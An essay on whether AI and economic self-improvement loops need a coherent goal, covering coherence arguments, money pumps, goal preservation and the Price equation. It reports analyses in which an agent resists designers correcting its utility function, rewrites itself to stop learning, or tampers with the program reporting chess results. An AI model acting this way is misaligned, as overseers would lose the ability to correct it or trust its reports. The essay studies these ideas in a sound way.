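# Can Self-Improvement Loops Run Without a Coherent Goal?

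## What the question asks, and the parts of a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop is a process in which gains in capability last and help produce further gains. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the usual example is a machine that designs a better machine. Economists and biologists study similar processes, in which industries or populations get better at something over many rounds of change. Theorists in one AI tradition expect an agent with a single consistent objective to drive the process, whereas accounts of markets and evolution mostly don't involve such an agent. The question is whether a loop can run, and keep running, when nothing in it has an objective of that kind.

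The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the machine version its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. AI companies now discuss the same prospect for their own products. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported the view at Anthropic that each new version of its Claude models might be "built by the version before it, without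 human involvement".

Good's argument concerns a machine's ability to design its successor. A machine with that ability will use it only if something leads it to, such as an objective of its own, an instruction from its owners, or competition among the companies that build such machines. The argument does not depend on which of these it is.

American retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, became more productive without anyone having to aim for that. Shopkeepers wanted profits and customers wanted goods. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan followed individual retail establishments in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* and found that the sector's labour productivity grew almost entirely because more productive new establishments displaced much less productive ones that closed. But the same economists report in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity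 Growth* that much of the shift from one establishment to another happened inside firms, as when a chain deliberately shuts a weak branch and opens a better one. An industry can therefore lack an overall aim even when its members make many deliberate choices.

### Four steps

Both pictures break down into the same steps. Something produces variants, such as new designs or new shops, a test of some kind determines which ones last, and the next round starts from those. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the loop for AI agents in nearly these terms: the system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds, and the modified system takes part in the next cycle. The scheme is older than its use in AI. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* identifies it in Karl Popper's account of trial and error-elimination, the psychologist Donald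 Campbell's "blind variation and selective retention", and the "generate and test" of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

The fourth step, repetition, matters more than it appears to. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, points out that Empedocles and Lucretius had already imagined nature producing varied creatures and culling the monsters. But they confined this to one period at the beginning of the world, so nothing built on the survivors. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the difference with the eye. Suppose that a genetic background X has everything an eye needs except one mutation, which occurs in one birth in a million. If a population produces ten carriers of X per generation, the mutation will take about 100,000 generations on average to appear in a carrier. If it produces a million carriers, the mutation will take about one. Without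 any foresight, selection can make X common for reasons unrelated to eyes, and this makes the eye far more likely to evolve.

Selection here means that a population changes because some variants last longer or multiply more than others. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) distinguishes two forms. Subset selection removes some of what exists, as when weak shops close, and can at best raise the average to the level of the best existing shop. Successor selection makes copies, as when other shops adopt a good shop's methods, and so creates more places where the next change might occur.

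In firms, the thing that varies is often a routine, a repeatable way of doing something that an organization can copy, change or drop. Hodgson and Knudsen treat a routine as a disposition, distinct from the behaviour it leads to, so a firm that works only on weekdays still has its routines on Sunday. Routines move between firms when employees change jobs or consultants bring methods with them, and imperfect copying produces new variants. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose 1982 model of competing firms founded much of this field, compared routines to genes.

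Fitness is the rate at which a variant gains copies or resources. Biologists use the word both for the number of offspring an organism has and for the number it can be expected to have. In either sense, a variant can be fitter without being more capable. A shop format may spread because its owner has cheap credit, and an AI model may spread because it flatters its users. Selection then favours the fitter variant without making anything work better. A market or a population is a self-improvement loop only to the extent that the variants that spread are also more capable, which has to be shown case by case.

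### Ordinary and recursive improvement

A loop can run for a long time without becoming any better at improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", explains why in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* by separating two levels. The object level includes cats and butterflies, and the meta level is the process of mutation, recombination and selection that produced them. Each new adaptation makes others possible, but genes rarely change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky counts the invention of cells, DNA and sex as exceptions. In his account, science is similar, because discoveries lead to further discoveries without changing the human brain that makes them.

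Recursive improvement is the stronger case, in which the system also gets better at finding improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a criterion for it. A successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information, and these gains must continue along a sequence of systems. Suppose one version needs 100 units of work for an improvement of a given size, the next needs 80, and the one after that needs 64. This sequence meets the criterion. Now suppose the work needed rises from 100 to 120 to 144 units, while the people and machines on the project go from doing 100 units of work a year to 200 and then 400. The three improvements take 1 year, 0.6 years and 0.36 years. Progress speeds up, but the sequence doesn't meet the criterion because each improvement takes more work than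 the last.

Sunehag thinks AI development may follow this second pattern, since better tools and shared knowledge increase the resources that go into each new model. Accelerating capability is therefore poor evidence of recursive improvement unless someone has also measured the work that produced it. Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimization does not by itself show that improvement is recursive. They find that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but they do not find reliable acceleration.

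Usage varies between papers. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to any AI system that helps to modify itself, keeps the changes and then uses the revised version. Many ordinary loops would meet this definition. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, which is much closer to Sunehag's idea.

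Neither usage requires the loop to be one program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technological development that people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and treats the "self" as purely structural. It lists three routes to improvement: better code and designs, reusable products such as tools and papers, and a division of labour that frees resources for more specialization. Humans improved their collective abilities in recent history mainly through the last two.

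### Coherent goals

A coherent goal is one consistent ranking of outcomes that guides all of a system's choices. A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no utility function can represent its choices, because the number for A would have to be higher than itself. According to coherence arguments, a system with preferences like these will lose resources and so come under pressure to become consistent.

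Goal-directedness is a looser notion, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organized around bringing about particular outcomes. A person who pursues a career and a family life with great energy, but trades one off against the other differently every week, is strongly goal-directed without having a coherent goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure that scores behaviour against a given utility function. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a thing has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps predict what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be an objective property of the system. The measure can still be useful, but two researchers with different models may give the same agent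 different scores.

The distinction matters for AI safety because, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu, 2024), coherent, goal-directed behaviour is a key prerequisite for an AI system to pursue unintended goals.

### Where the criterion lies

Every loop needs a criterion, meaning whatever decides which variants last, whether or not anyone intends it. It can lie in four places:

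- In an objective inside one agent. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial by its own objective.
- In a single test from outside. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding agent that edits its own program, keeps changes according to results on tests that its designers picked.
- In several criteria that conflict. Three managers who rank projects in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB will, by majority vote, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
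- In nothing beyond survival or copying. Bacteria that divide faster leave more descendants, though nobody has set speed of division as a standard.

Each manager has a consistent ranking, but the committee they form does not, so a group can lack a coherent goal even when each of its members has one. The committee can still approve some projects and drop others.

The claim that no criterion exists anywhere in the loop is easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that the system doing the improving has no coherent goal. The strong claim is close to a contradiction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement so that a version is "better" only according to some evaluator. If nothing sorted the variants, chance would determine which ones lasted (biologists call this drift), and there would be no reason to expect capability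 to rise. Even the bacteria face a criterion, which their surroundings supply. The weak claim is the one worth arguing about, and only the first item on the list rules it out outright.

An outside test does not amount to a coherent goal either, even when it yields a single number. The number ranks candidate programs on a set of tasks, not states of the world, and an agent that survives the test may act on no consistent ranking anywhere else. Whether a loop seems to have a goal also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The criterion is external to the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, but internal to a larger system that includes the tests and the people who chose them, and that larger system looks a good deal more purposeful. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. The answer is partly a choice, so sceptics and enthusiasts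 can each draw the boundary to suit their view, by including or excluding people who have a purpose. Evidence from any particular loop therefore means little until the boundary is fixed.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish loops that improve against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended loops that also change the criterion. Nearly all the work they survey uses a fixed evaluator. Current AI experiments therefore provide much more evidence about loops with a single outside test than about loops that revise their own standard of success.

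### What would count as evidence

Short, narrow loops without a coherent goal are easy to find, so the argument is about how long improvement lasts and how far it extends. Yudkowsky's essay offers two measures, generality and accumulation. Generality is the range of different things a process can produce. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. Accumulation is whether products grow more complex over time because later ones build on earlier ones. Evolution does well on both measures, and so do humans, thanks to language and writing.

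Yudkowsky adds that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions. This is a considerable concession from a writer so closely associated with the prospect of an intelligence explosion, and it comes close to showing that ordinary improvement doesn't need a coherent goal. It is much weaker evidence about recursive improvement, because in both cases the process that did the improving stayed largely fixed. Natural selection also took millions of years to produce complex new designs.

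Good evidence that loops can run without a coherent goal would be a loop that continues for many rounds and across varied tasks, with gains that hold up under independent tests, even though the improving system fails consistency checks. To extend that conclusion to recursive improvement, the work needed for each improvement would also have to fall from one version to the next. The opposing view would gain support if such loops regularly stalled or stayed confined to one kind of task while comparable systems with a single objective kept improving, or if systems became more coherent as they became more capable. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, variation and selection sometimes build machinery that improves things by other means, as evolution did when it produced brains that can reason and plan. A loop without a coherent goal could similarly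 produce a system that has one.

The pace of improvement is a separate question. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes a 2008 post by Yudkowsky as predicting that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, will either flatten out or improve explosively ("FOOM"), and that progress at a human pace is very unlikely. Steady, moderate gains over many rounds would count against that forecast but would not show whether the system had a coherent goal.

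Human purposes are the hardest thing to control for. Chen and colleagues observe that people still set the direction of AI research, and they divide that job into checking whether a result is good and deciding beforehand what is worth checking. Better automatic tests help with the first. If a loop keeps running only because people keep giving it new things to test, it shows that the AI agent inside can work without a coherent goal, but leaves open whether the loop could continue without human input.

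## Arguments that a self-improver needs or acquires one coherent goal

A self-improvement loop can start without a coherent goal and later acquire one, because a system able to inspect and rewrite itself might find and remove the inconsistencies in its preferences. In a 2008 talk on the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would go through this change.

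### Omohundro's argument

The argument applies to any system that acts to reach a goal, whatever the goal and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A powerful enough system can change its own software. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything the system does from then on, so such a change serves almost any goal.

Self-modification is risky because a rewrite that subtly alters the goal lasts, and it spoils the whole future as judged by the present goal. Omohundro therefore expects the system to study itself closely before changing anything and to work out exactly what its goals are, since its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. It will often find that some of them conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game is worth, and a utility function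 gives each a weight.

The next step is to show that the weights must be consistent. Omohundro relies here on the expected utility theorem, which goes back to work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The original theorem starts from axioms about rational choice, which an AI system that came about haphazardly need not obey. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, instead based the argument on wasted resources. Everything a system does uses up space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). A system with inconsistent preferences will sometimes use these up and get nothing it values in return, so it has a reason to repair the inconsistency.

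Finally, the system will protect the resulting goal from change. An agent that loves books has strong reason to stop anyone from giving it the goal of burning them, because its future self would then work against what it now values. Omohundro allows a few unusual exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a visible desire for revenge to deter attackers.

Omohundro contrasts self-improving systems with evolution and economic competition. Evolution corrects irrational behaviour only in situations that come up, and competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. For example, a bird once took its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival, and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, those that ignored them would have outbred the rest. A self-improving system, however, would look for every weakness it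 could have. The argument is therefore compatible with markets and populations that improve for a long time while remaining inconsistent in places, but it predicts that a system which redesigns itself by reasoning will not remain inconsistent.

### Losing money in a circle

The standard illustration of such a loss in decision theory is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and $100. A trader offers B in exchange for C, and the agent pays $1. The trader then offers A for B and C for A, and the agent pays $1 each time. The agent now has C again, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has C and $1. Omohundro's version needs no trader. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis keeps driving from one to the next until the fuel runs out.

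Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. An agent that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60% will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

The pump works only if the agent judges each swap on its own. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming: B for C, A for B, and C for A. It can reason backwards from the last offer, where it would pay to swap A for C if it held A. Accepting A at the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it will refuse and keep B. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer, pays $1 for B, and stops. The agent still has circular preferences but has lost nothing by its own standards. Decision theorists have constructed other sequences of offers that exploit some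 agents with foresight, so looking ahead is not a complete defence. But the example shows that a system can limit its losses by changing how it trades, without changing its preferences.

Repairs also use resources. If a trader turns up once a year and takes $3, a $500 redesign would need more than 160 years to pay for itself. Omohundro accepts this, and expects a system to remove its irrationalities only where doing so doesn't take too many resources. It is therefore plausible that a capable self-improver would repair its more damaging inconsistencies, but much less plausible that it would repair all of them.

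### A loop with the goal built in

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a coherent goal from the start, so the question of how one arises doesn't apply to it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the machine as able to rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its future expected utility.

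Suppose such a machine gains utility by solving equations and finds a routine that might solve them in half the time. It installs the routine once it proves, from a formal description of its own code and surroundings, that doing so will raise its expected utility. Until then it keeps the old routine, even if the new one is better. Many useful improvements depend on messy facts about the world, so their benefit would be very hard to prove.

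The Gödel machine's self-improvement loop depends entirely on its utility function, because the machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would increase expected utility. This shows that a coherent goal is enough to define a self-improvement loop, but not that a loop needs one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, replaces both the proof and the internal utility function with external tests.

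### What the theorems leave open

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that consistency does not imply the pursuit of goals. Shah accepts that there are many arguments for expected utility as the correct way to reason, but points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches in that order and 0 to everything else. Everitt and colleagues show formally that for any policy (a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far), there is a utility function that takes its maximum value if and only if the latest action follows the policy.

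The objection also applies to the money pump, because circular trades are a waste only for an agent that cares about where it ends up and not about how it gets there. The agent that spent $99 to end up with the same C may have wanted that series of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

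The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems often cited as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it doesn't maximize expected utility, and found that none of them states this. A strategy is dominated if it is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a typical example, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent likes at least one as much as the other. The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent's preferences, but doesn't show that violating an axiom makes the agent liable to pursue dominated strategies. That takes a separate argument for each axiom. Money pumps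 go some way towards showing it for circular preferences, but it is much harder to show for incomplete ones.

The theorem proves one part of the argument, that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as though it maximized expected utility. It does not prove Omohundro's stronger claim that any agent with no exploitable weakness must behave this way. An agent can also maximize some utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense, although people may build or train systems to have goals for other reasons.

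### A pressure of unknown strength

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but thinks it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace has tried to supply one. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by her research group, AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Grace replies that coherence arguments matter if they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, because the argument was never really about what is logically possible.

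In Grace's view, an agent's consistency depends on what goes on inside it as well as on how it acts. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but most people would expect only the second couple to drive off once they agree.

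The same point applies to a software assistant that spends its owner's money. It buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the assistant prefers better memberships and prefers its owner to have more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace names three ways such a reason could lead to more consistent agents: the agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection procedure may favour more consistent versions, or consistent agents may outcompete the others.

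Grace also expects most repairs to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were, but with fewer conflicts. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of balls. Since an agent affects the world more when its preferences don't conflict, such repairs would tend to make agents more goal-directed.

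This is plausible, but it depends on how an agent goes about the repair. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because apples beat bananas, which equal oranges, which equal pears, which beat apples. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. If the agent pays $1 for every swap it strictly prefers and makes neutral swaps for free, it now loses $2 each time around the circle instead of $3. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones but doesn't claim to know.

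Some systems may have no internal pressure towards consistency. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but nothing within it would push it towards consistency unless some of its reflexes led it to examine and alter itself. If engineers repeatedly tested this robot and kept the best version each time, it would be part of a self-improvement loop, but only Grace's second and third routes would apply. They would remove only those inconsistencies that lowered its scores or let a rival get ahead, much as evolution would have acted on the bird.

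The strength of this pressure is an empirical question. Humans have been under some version of it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in simple lottery experiments. A system that can edit its own code might change much faster, though. Researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI models are and whether their coherence changes with capability.

### Committees that nobody can pump

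A committee that votes by majority, like the three managers ranking projects, can have the same circular preferences as the agent with A, B and C. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has pointed out that a committee avoids this if it requires unanimity. In his committee, the members are subagents, simpler agents inside one system that each have their own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if at least one member gains and none loses.

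Suppose a committee has two subagents, one that cares only about a program's speed and one that cares only about its accuracy. Design P scores 5 on both. Design Q scores 8 for speed and 3 for accuracy. The committee will not move from P to Q, because accuracy would fall, or from Q to P, because speed would fall. A single utility function would therefore have to give P and Q the same value. A third design, P+, scores 5 for speed and 6 for accuracy. The committee will not move between P+ and Q either, for the same reasons, so P+ must also have the same value as Q, and therefore as P. But the committee will move from P to P+, since accuracy improves and speed stays the same, so no utility function can represent its choices.

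Nobody can money-pump the committee, however, because every change it accepts raises at least one score and lowers none, so no series of changes can bring it back to where it started. Thornley's objection matters here because the committee violates the completeness axiom and has no coherent goal, yet wastes nothing by going in circles. It can also drive a self-improvement loop by accepting one such change after another.

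A committee that must approve changes unanimously will reject some improvements. If a random change is equally likely to help or harm each member's criterion, independently of the others, a committee of two will approve one change in four, and a committee of ten about one in a thousand. Eventually every available change may harm at least one criterion, and then the loop stops.

Wentworth later argued that this gives the members a reason to merge their interests. Suppose two opportunities are equally likely to arise. One adds 4 to speed and takes 1 from accuracy, while the other adds 4 to accuracy and takes 1 from speed. The committee would veto both. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each gains 1.5 on average. Once bound by this contract, they act as though they were maximizing the sum of speed and accuracy, which is a single utility function. Omohundro had remarked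 that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, and a contract would be one way to end the conflict.

The members have to foresee the opportunities, agree on a rate of exchange, and be unable to back out, since whoever loses when an opportunity arrives will want to use the veto after all. Firms have courts to enforce their contracts, but it is far from obvious that the competing tendencies inside an AI model have anything similar. The reply therefore establishes an incentive but leaves open whether real systems can act on it. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* adds a caution about the starting point. One speaker cites the idea that a system is acting like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it, and the other agrees only that it is "agent-like with respect to you". A trader with different goods to offer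 might still be able to extract resources from it.

### Whether the goal survives the loop

Even a self-improver with a coherent goal could lose it while modifying itself. Omohundro claimed that it would protect the goal, and Everitt and colleagues tested this claim by working out what different ideal agents would do. In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and values later utility less by a constant factor per step, called the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after, so the total can be at most 10. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next.

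Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It types the command, which guarantees the maximum total, and no longer cares about chess.
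- An "ignorant" agent judges by its current function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may ruin itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its current function and correctly predicts how its altered self would behave. It sees that it would play worse chess, and leaves the function alone.

For the realistic agent, the researchers proved that every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. An agent that chooses optimally will not pick a successor that does worse by the same standard, so the next version is optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to every version after it. This proof of goal preservation assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each self-modification would do. Even if it preserves its goal, the chess agent could still tamper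 with the program that reports who won.

Protecting a goal can hinder improvement. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility, and a loop that depends on new variants would then run short of them.

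Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimization. They considered an agent whose choices at the start give it an expected utility within a small amount ε of the best possible. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so a loss of δ at step *t* counts at the start as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. This can't exceed ε, so the later loss can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1), which grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

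With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the agent gives up at most 1% of the possible total of 10 at the outset. The permitted loss rises to about 0.29 by step 11, about 1 by step 23, and the entire 10 by step 45. The agent's successors can therefore become useless, but so late that the agent counts this as only a small loss when it starts. The more heavily it discounts the future, the sooner this can happen.

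Other imperfections are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues found that self-modification does not increase the worst-case loss for an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Nor does that possible loss grow over time. Their results concern the worst case, and they stress that not every imperfect optimizer will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it. An outside test in every round would provide roughly the kind of correction they leave out, since it would reject a successor whose results had collapsed. A loop with such a test may therefore be sturdier in this respect than one that relies on the agent's own goal.

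### When a coherent agent would decline to improve

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), describes a case in which a coherent goal stops part of the self-improvement loop. Gans models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in a world where the strong can take everything from the weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it.

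The paperclip AI then has the same problem with its creation that people have with theirs. An AI that specializes in gaining power would become stronger than the AI that switched it on, would want resources for its own purposes, and could take them. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips. It can make some without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist off. It does switch on research AIs, so improvement continues in research but not in seeking power. It switches them on because they can't seize anything and would refuse to build a power-seeking AI for the same reason it does.

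Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it acquires. The specialist could never be quite certain that it had finished, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. A more serious objection is that an AI might improve by altering itself, without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal. Gans concedes that the result fails in that case and leaves open whether an AI could commit itself to keeping its goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which it could, but the results on imperfect optimizers are a reason to doubt that a real system would meet them.

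If a successor would achieve five times as much as the present system by keeping the same goal, and nothing of value otherwise, the present system should build it only if the chance of keeping the goal is above 20%. If the successor would achieve only 10% more, the chance has to be above 91%. A cautious agent with a coherent goal would therefore find small steps the hardest to justify. The risk also accumulates. With a 95% chance of surviving each step, the goal has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A loop that selects versions by outside tests has no such reason for restraint, because it keeps the higher-scoring version whether or not that version shares its predecessor's aims. Experiments are needed to show how well AI systems can predict the aims of the systems they help to build.

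## The mathematics of improvement by selection

The amount a loop can improve by selecting versions with outside tests depends on how much the versions differ in success and how faithfully they are copied. The evolutionary theorist George Price combined these two factors in a single equation around 1970.

### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. Suppose an industry uses several routines, one of which has a share *q* of the industry and a productivity *z*. By the next round, its share is *q*′ and its copies have productivity *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is the change due to copying. The routine's relative fitness *w* is *q*′/*q*, the factor by which its share changed. Since the shares add up to 1 in both rounds, the average of *w*, weighted by the old shares, is always 1.

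The new mean productivity is the sum of *q* × *w* × (*z* + Δ*z*) over all the routines, and the old mean is the sum of *q* × *z*. Write E for an average weighted by the old shares. Subtracting the old mean from the new one gives

change in mean *z* = [E(*wz*) − E(*z*)] + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Because E(*w*) is 1, the part in square brackets equals E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the definition of a covariance. The Price equation is therefore

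change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when more productive routines tend to gain share. The other part is the transmission term, the average difference between copies and originals, weighted by how widely each routine spreads.

For example, three routines with productivity 1, 2 and 3 each start with a third of the industry, and each grows in proportion to its productivity.

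| Productivity | Share before | Relative fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

Mean productivity rises from 2 to 2.33 in one round. The whole gain comes from the change in the routines' shares, since no routine has become more productive.

Suppose that copying loses 0.4 on average, perhaps because new staff forget some of the steps. The selection term is still 0.33, but the transmission term is −0.4, so the mean falls to 1.93. If the same loss occurs in the next round, selection adds only 0.29 because the shares have become less even, and the mean drops to 1.82.

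Gardner points out that the selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. Here the variance is 0.67 and the slope is 0.5, which again gives 0.33. The term would be zero if all the routines were equally productive, or if productivity were unrelated to growth. It would be negative if the least productive routine grew three times as fast as the most productive one, and the mean would then fall from 2 to 1.67.

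The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what will happen next. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to be told that, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in general terms. This definition doesn't refer to anyone's aims, since *w* records only which variants gained share. Selection can therefore raise capability without a coherent goal anywhere in the system, but whether it does depends on the size and sign of the two terms.

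### Selection uses up variety

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher had published a related result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself and the copies are perfect. The transmission term is then zero, and mean fitness rises in each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls.

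Growth in the three-routine example is proportional to productivity, so the theorem applies to productivity too. With perfect copying, mean productivity rises from 2 to 2.33, 2.57 and 2.72 in the first three rounds. After ten rounds it is 2.98, and the best routine has 98% of the industry, so selection has removed nearly all the differences it works on. The mean approaches 3 but can't pass it, because no routine has a productivity above 3.

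Sustained improvement therefore needs a supply of better variants. If a routine with productivity 4 appears in 1% of an industry where everyone else is at 3, it will take 16 rounds to spread to more than half of the industry. A routine with productivity 31 in an industry at 30 will take about 140 rounds, because its relative advantage is much smaller. Improvements of a fixed size thus take longer to spread as productivity rises, and an industry can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the available improvements get larger.

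The same exhaustion can occur when an AI model learns from its own best output. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users several pictures for each request, and the ones users choose can end up in the training data for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if each new model trains only on such choices. It assumes that every picture has a score, and that a user's chance of choosing a picture is its score divided by the total for the pictures on offer. If the user sees *K* pictures at a time, the average score rises in each round by at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times the variance in scores, divided by the highest score that the first model could produce. When *K* is very large, a picture's share grows in proportion to its score, as the routines did.

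The average score then climbs to that maximum and the variance falls to zero. The model never has access to the scores, which affect it only through users' choices. It can therefore improve by a criterion it doesn't represent, but it ends up producing only the best of what the first model could already make. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if some of the original data is mixed back in at every round, the average score stays above its starting level and the model stays within a bounded distance of the original. This preserves variety but adds nothing better than what was there at the start.

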